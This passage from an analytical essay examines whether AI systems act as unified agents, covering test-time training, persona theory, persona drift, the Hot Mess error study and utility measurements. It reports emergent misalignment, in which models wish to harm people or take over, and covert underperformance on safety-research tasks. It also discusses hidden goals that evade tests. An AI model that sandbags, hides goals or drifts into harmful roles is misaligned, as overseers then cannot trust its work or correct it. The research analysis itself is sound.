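Test-time training avoids most of these difficulties by changing the model's weights for only one task. For the miniature puzzle above, a system could train the model to predict the second example's output from its input and the first example, then swap the two examples and repeat. Rotating and reflecting the grids turns these two exercises into 16, and swapping colours produces many more. After a few steps of gradient descent, the model attempts the real question. The system usually then restores the original weights, which preserves the model's earlier abilities but loses what it learned from the puzzle.

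The method produced the breakthrough in the 2024 competition, reaching 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and the 2025 winners used it to score 24% on ARC-AGI-2. It can also work with almost no prior knowledge. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer that starts from random weights and trains for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learns from the example pairs in about 1,000 puzzles, including the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solves 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that TRM, a model with 7 million weights, does about as well on both benchmarks.

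By December 2026 a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Frieder's system, which uses a pretrained model more than 2,000 times as large, reached 87.22% on the same leaderboard. Most of the ability to solve the harder puzzles evidently still comes from pretraining. But by Chollet's measure the small models do better than their scores suggest, because they start with so little prior knowledge.

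### Patel's bottleneck

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that continual learning is what current systems lack. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argued that people's usefulness at work depends less on raw intelligence than on building up context, studying their own failures and making small improvements as they practise. A language model may start out better than a new employee, but unlike the employee, it won't have improved after six months.

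Patel compared prompting to teaching the saxophone through notes passed from one student to the next. Each student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying the piece. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel also doubted that a written summary of a long session could preserve what the model had come to understand, at least outside software. For these reasons, Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as people do.

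The results with compaction count against part of this argument. Summaries preserved enough for GPT-6.2 Astra to play every game almost perfectly, and the games aren't software tasks. But people who finished a game took a median of eight minutes, and its rules fit into a page of notes. Six months in a job involves learning much more than that. Playing the saxophone is also a physical skill, and notes convey physical skills worst.

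In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

That progress doesn't show that anyone has solved continual learning. Mathematicians write their results down, so a model can build on earlier work by reading it, and a proof checker can verify its attempts. Much of AI research is similar, since researchers record their code and experiments. Patel's original argument still applies to jobs where important lessons are never written down, but such jobs may hold back AI development less than Patel once thought. If AI systems match the best AI researchers, they can also work on continual learning.

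## Whether a trained model acts as one agent

A system could learn every new game quickly and still have no settled goals. Persistent goals and consistent behaviour across contexts, two of the four marks of unified, fluid agency, require the same beliefs and priorities to guide a system from one answer to the next. Language models in particular may not meet this requirement, because pretraining teaches them to continue the writing of millions of people who disagree with one another.

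### Many characters in one predictor

A language model infers things that a prompt doesn't state, including who wrote it. Its prediction is therefore an average over possible authors, weighted by how well each one fits the text so far. The next-token loss doesn't reward the model for having views of its own, since the model has to predict a revolutionary pamphlet as accurately as a banker's memoirs.

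Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot's behaviour as role play. The chatbot's software puts a short script introducing a helpful assistant before the conversation, and the model continues the text as such a character would. Unlike an actor, who knows the part in advance, the model has only a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, which Shanahan and colleagues call a superposition of characters.

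Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an animal and learns that it is a large African mammal that eats plants. The user gives up, and the chatbot names the giraffe. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot may name the elephant, which fits the earlier answers equally well. Someone who had really chosen an animal would name the same one every time. They note that an agent could avoid the problem by recording its choice in a hidden monologue. Today's reasoning models can do this, as long as the harness keeps their private reasoning.

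A character can settle in the same gradual way. Suppose the start of a conversation fits a patient teacher and a sarcastic one equally well, and the model happens to produce a remark that is nine times as likely from the sarcastic teacher. Given the text so far, the sarcastic teacher is now 90% likely, so more sarcasm will probably follow. The same mechanism causes self-delusion, in which a model treats its own choices as evidence. Here it makes behaviour more consistent within a conversation, but the character depends on chance and may differ in the next conversation.

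Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the network has no beliefs or goals of its own, though its characters can appear to have them. They add that the distinction starts to look "a little moot" once a character can send emails, because the emails have the same effects either way. Their argument mainly concerns models that have only been pretrained, whereas the systems people use have had much further training.

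### How later training favours one character

Later training consists largely of conversations in which developers reinforce the assistant's good answers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that this mostly refines one of the characters the model could already play. Each training example works as evidence about what sort of person would answer that way, and the model becomes more likely to play such a person.

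The most striking evidence is emergent misalignment. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though nothing in the training examples did so. Marks and colleagues argue that a programmer who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious character more likely. The wider effect disappeared when researchers had the user explicitly ask for insecure code, because a helpful programmer might well comply.

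This is good evidence of some unity. If a model's coding and its conversation were separate skills, we would not expect bad habits in one to spread to the other. This spread also shows that the unity can be dangerous, since a narrow mistake in training can change the model's whole character.

Other behaviour fits the theory less well. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to combine two traits, a habit of answering "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and a good knowledge of arithmetic, as an actor might struggle with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if any strange behaviour can count as bad acting.

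### How stable the character is

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how firmly training fixes the character in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the model's internal activity for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the ordinary assistant was close to one end of this direction. Roles such as reviewer and consultant lay towards the same end, and roles such as bard and ghost lay towards the other. The researchers could therefore track how far a model had moved from its usual character by measuring its activity along a similar line from the average role to the assistant.

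Next, they had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models under test stayed close to the assistant while they helped with code and writing. They drifted away when users discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them on the nature of AI. All three models drifted, although nobody was trying to make them misbehave.

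The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how much this had changed since the model's previous reply. So how assistant-like the model was depended mostly on what the user had just written, although the user's messages also reflected the earlier conversation. By contrast, a single message rarely changes a person's character.

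Drift matters because safe behaviour is part of the assistant's character. When Lu and colleagues prompted the models to play a role likely to comply with harmful requests, 65% to 89% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without the role. Whenever the activity along the assistant direction fell below its typical value, they then raised it to that value and left everything else unchanged. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

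Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its character. The three models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may hold their character better. But the experiment shows that a model can be good at its work without a very stable character, and that engineers can add some stability from outside.

### Whether the character is the whole agent

Even a stable character might not be the only source of goals in the network. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the assistant and could stop doing so. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims of its own. In between, training might have produced a simple mechanism that selects characters. For example, if developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever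 character holds a user's attention, even if none of the characters aims to keep users engaged.

In one test, a user's message offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. The heads task is a probability puzzle, a kind of task the model tends to choose, and the tails task is to help poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The bias appeared across 50 versions of the test, including versions that swapped heads and tails. Before its later training, the same model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

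The model was writing the user's words at that point, so the assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the assistant's. This could mean that the network itself has acquired preferences, or only that a character's preferences affect nearby text. Other behaviour suggests that the preferences have limited influence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the request as if it were a line in a data file, much as a purely pretrained model might.

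Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the matter. They point out that networks that learned chess and Go from scratch by reinforcement learning became goal-directed without human characters to copy. As developers use more reinforcement learning, more of a model's agency might come from outside the character. This training grew substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not notice the character becoming a worse guide to the model's behaviour.

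### The Hot Mess study

A unified agent with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, unlike a disorganised one, whose failures should vary widely. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to study the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions such as whether the model would object to being switched off. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they used ten sets of worked examples and took three answers with each set.

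They then divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around their average. The study's main measure is the variance divided by the total error, which is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

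For all the models and tasks, the variance share rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions in software tasks. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had a higher variance share even though its accuracy was similar. This check is sensible, but some questions may have more answers that a long argument can make plausible, in which case the result would partly reflect the questions and not the models.

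Model size had a less consistent effect. As the Qwen3 models grew, the share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these transformers got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so size helped them learn the right target more than it helped them reach it reliably.

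### What the ratio measures

A question with two possible answers shows what this ratio can and can't tell us. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and suppose the model is right with probability *p*. Its average score is *p*, while the target is 1, so

$$\text{bias}^2 = (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{error} = 1-p$$

Dividing the variance by the error gives *p*. For a single question with two options, the variance share therefore equals the accuracy.

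| Chance of a right answer | Squared error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row has the highest variance share because its few errors differ from what it usually does. Yet most people would call it the most coherent of the three, or at least as coherent as the first.

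Across many questions, the ratio also depends on how the errors are distributed among them. Suppose two models each get 90% of their answers right on a set of ten questions. The first has a 90% chance of being right on every question, which gives it a variance share of 0.9, while the second is always right on nine questions and always wrong on the tenth, which gives it a share of 0. The ratio therefore contains information that accuracy doesn't. The table also doesn't account for the finding about long reasoning, because accuracy was lower on questions that needed longer reasoning, and in the table lower accuracy goes with a lower share.

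*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this ratio is not incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever made a mistake, while a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. It also objects to conclusions about future superintelligent systems, because an AI could pursue a harmful goal very effectively and still make its rare errors at random. Another response, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the ratio combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

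One of the study's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for AI safety, and said the team planned to revise the paper and the blog post about it. In the revised versions, Hägele and colleagues use "error incoherence" instead and explain that it describes the make-up of the errors, not how often they occur.

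Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the study, apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post but defended the research. He argues that companies already work hard to reduce total errors, so the open question is what kind of errors will remain. If they are mostly variance, a model that pursues a wrong goal is less likely to pursue the same one in every copy and at every moment. A model with a secret goal would consistently produce the wrong outcome, so its errors would appear as bias.

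The reply is reasonable for observable errors, but a model with a secret goal might behave well in every test and so make no errors to analyse. The study is also only weak evidence about goals, because most of its questions test knowledge and skill. A student who guesses differently each time on a hard physics question may still have very firm priorities. The study does show that the models of 2025 were unreliable over long stretches of work, and an agent needs to be reliable to carry out any goal.

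### Evidence for consistent preferences

A more direct test of unity is to ask a model what it prefers and check whether the answers fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented language models with pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes and made them choose one of each pair. They asked each question in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. They then looked for a utility for each outcome that would explain the choices. Their model gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and some random variation σ<sub>x</sub>, so that

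$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal curve. If one outcome's average utility is higher by 1 and both variations are 1, the model should choose it 76% of the time.

More capable language models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of choices among three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. If a model follows a fixed ranking with probability *p* on each pair, the chance of a cycle is *p*(1 − *p*), so a rate below 1% implies about 99% agreement with the ranking. When Mazeika and colleagues asked questions without listing the options, the largest models gave the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

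Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But such a ratio can exaggerate a slight preference. The researchers assumed that utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, which gives

$$U = a\ln N + b$$

If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. With *a* at 0.1, a difference in *b* of 0.23 gives a rate of ten to one. The model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 56% of the time if each outcome had random variation of 1.

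The larger dispute is whether the choices reveal values at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the related claim that language models have stable cultural values. It found that the apparent values changed with the question format, and that small changes in method could greatly affect the conclusions. A forced choice also produces an answer even when a model has no real preference. Presenting the options in both orders helps, because a model that always picks the first option then counts as indifferent. But this doesn't show what the model would do in a different kind of task.

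Consistency can also come from knowledge. A model that knows most people prefer a larger prize to a smaller one will rank a hundred prizes without cycles, even if it would do nothing to obtain them. That might explain why more capable models are more consistent. The coin test is valuable as separate evidence because the model's later training affected the result even though nobody asked the model for its preference.

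These findings don't contradict the Hot Mess study, because a system can rank outcomes consistently and still be unreliable at bringing them about. It is often hard to tell from behaviour alone whether consistent preferences or unreliability explains a result. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, but about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. This fits fragmented behaviour, but it also fits a consistent value, since the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

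### Whether intelligence needs a single agent

People are general agents by most definitions, yet their choices depend on framing, so general intelligence by those definitions does not require perfectly consistent preferences. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 of them, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble. Only 22% chose the same programme when the description said that 400 people would die.

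Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought that a single mind is made up of many smaller processes. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he describes a child building a tower of blocks. A process called Builder uses simpler processes to find a block, pick it up and put it in place, and none of these simpler processes contains any knowledge of towers. Another process pushes the child to knock the tower down, and hunger competes with play. If the processes involved in play keep interfering with one another, play loses control and the child goes to eat. On this view, intelligence comes from how the parts are organised, and a person's sense of being one self is partly a simplification. A network that contains many characters would then be more like a human mind than it first appears.

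In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler goes further and proposes that general intelligence could take the form of "comprehensive AI services" rather than a single mind. Each service would do a limited job, such as designing a part or checking a design for faults. Some would develop new services, so together they could do anything people ask for, including tasks that no existing service can do. No system would need goals beyond its own job, and the lasting goals would belong to the people who order the work.

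The writer Gwern Branwen had already raised the main objection to this kind of proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argued that competition will favour agents, because a system that can choose its own actions, including what to find out and when to keep thinking, will usually do better than one that waits for instructions. The rise of coding agents supports this argument, since they now choose thousands of steps for themselves. But their goals normally end with the task, as Drexler expected. Drexler was less accurate about specialisation, because one general model now often does the work of many separate services.

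The best test so far of intelligence without a single agent came in September 2026, when OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. If every agent worked the whole time, that adds up to about 100 years of continuous work.

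Mathematics suits a large team because the agents can disagree without doing harm. Only one attempt has to succeed, and a proof checker can reject those that fail. Variance is an advantage here, although it counts as a fault in the Hot Mess study, because 10,000 identical attempts would be no better than one. The agents can also share partial results.

It is less clear who chose the direction of the work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. In either case, people had stated the problem long before, so the agents didn't have to agree on a goal.

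They would have to agree if they were running a hospital or a company, where goals conflict and no program can check the result. Consistent agents don't necessarily make a consistent team. Suppose three agents rank three plans as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | B | C |
| Agent 2 | B | C | A |
| Agent 3 | C | A | B |

A team of AI agents can have cyclic preferences even if each agent's own preferences are consistent. Suppose one agent ranks three plans in the order A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If they vote on two plans at a time, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the team could go on changing plans forever. Human organisations avoid this by giving someone the final decision or by fixing the order of votes. A team of AI agents needs a similar rule to keep to one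 goal, and the rule can come from its designers, a lead agent or the people it works for.
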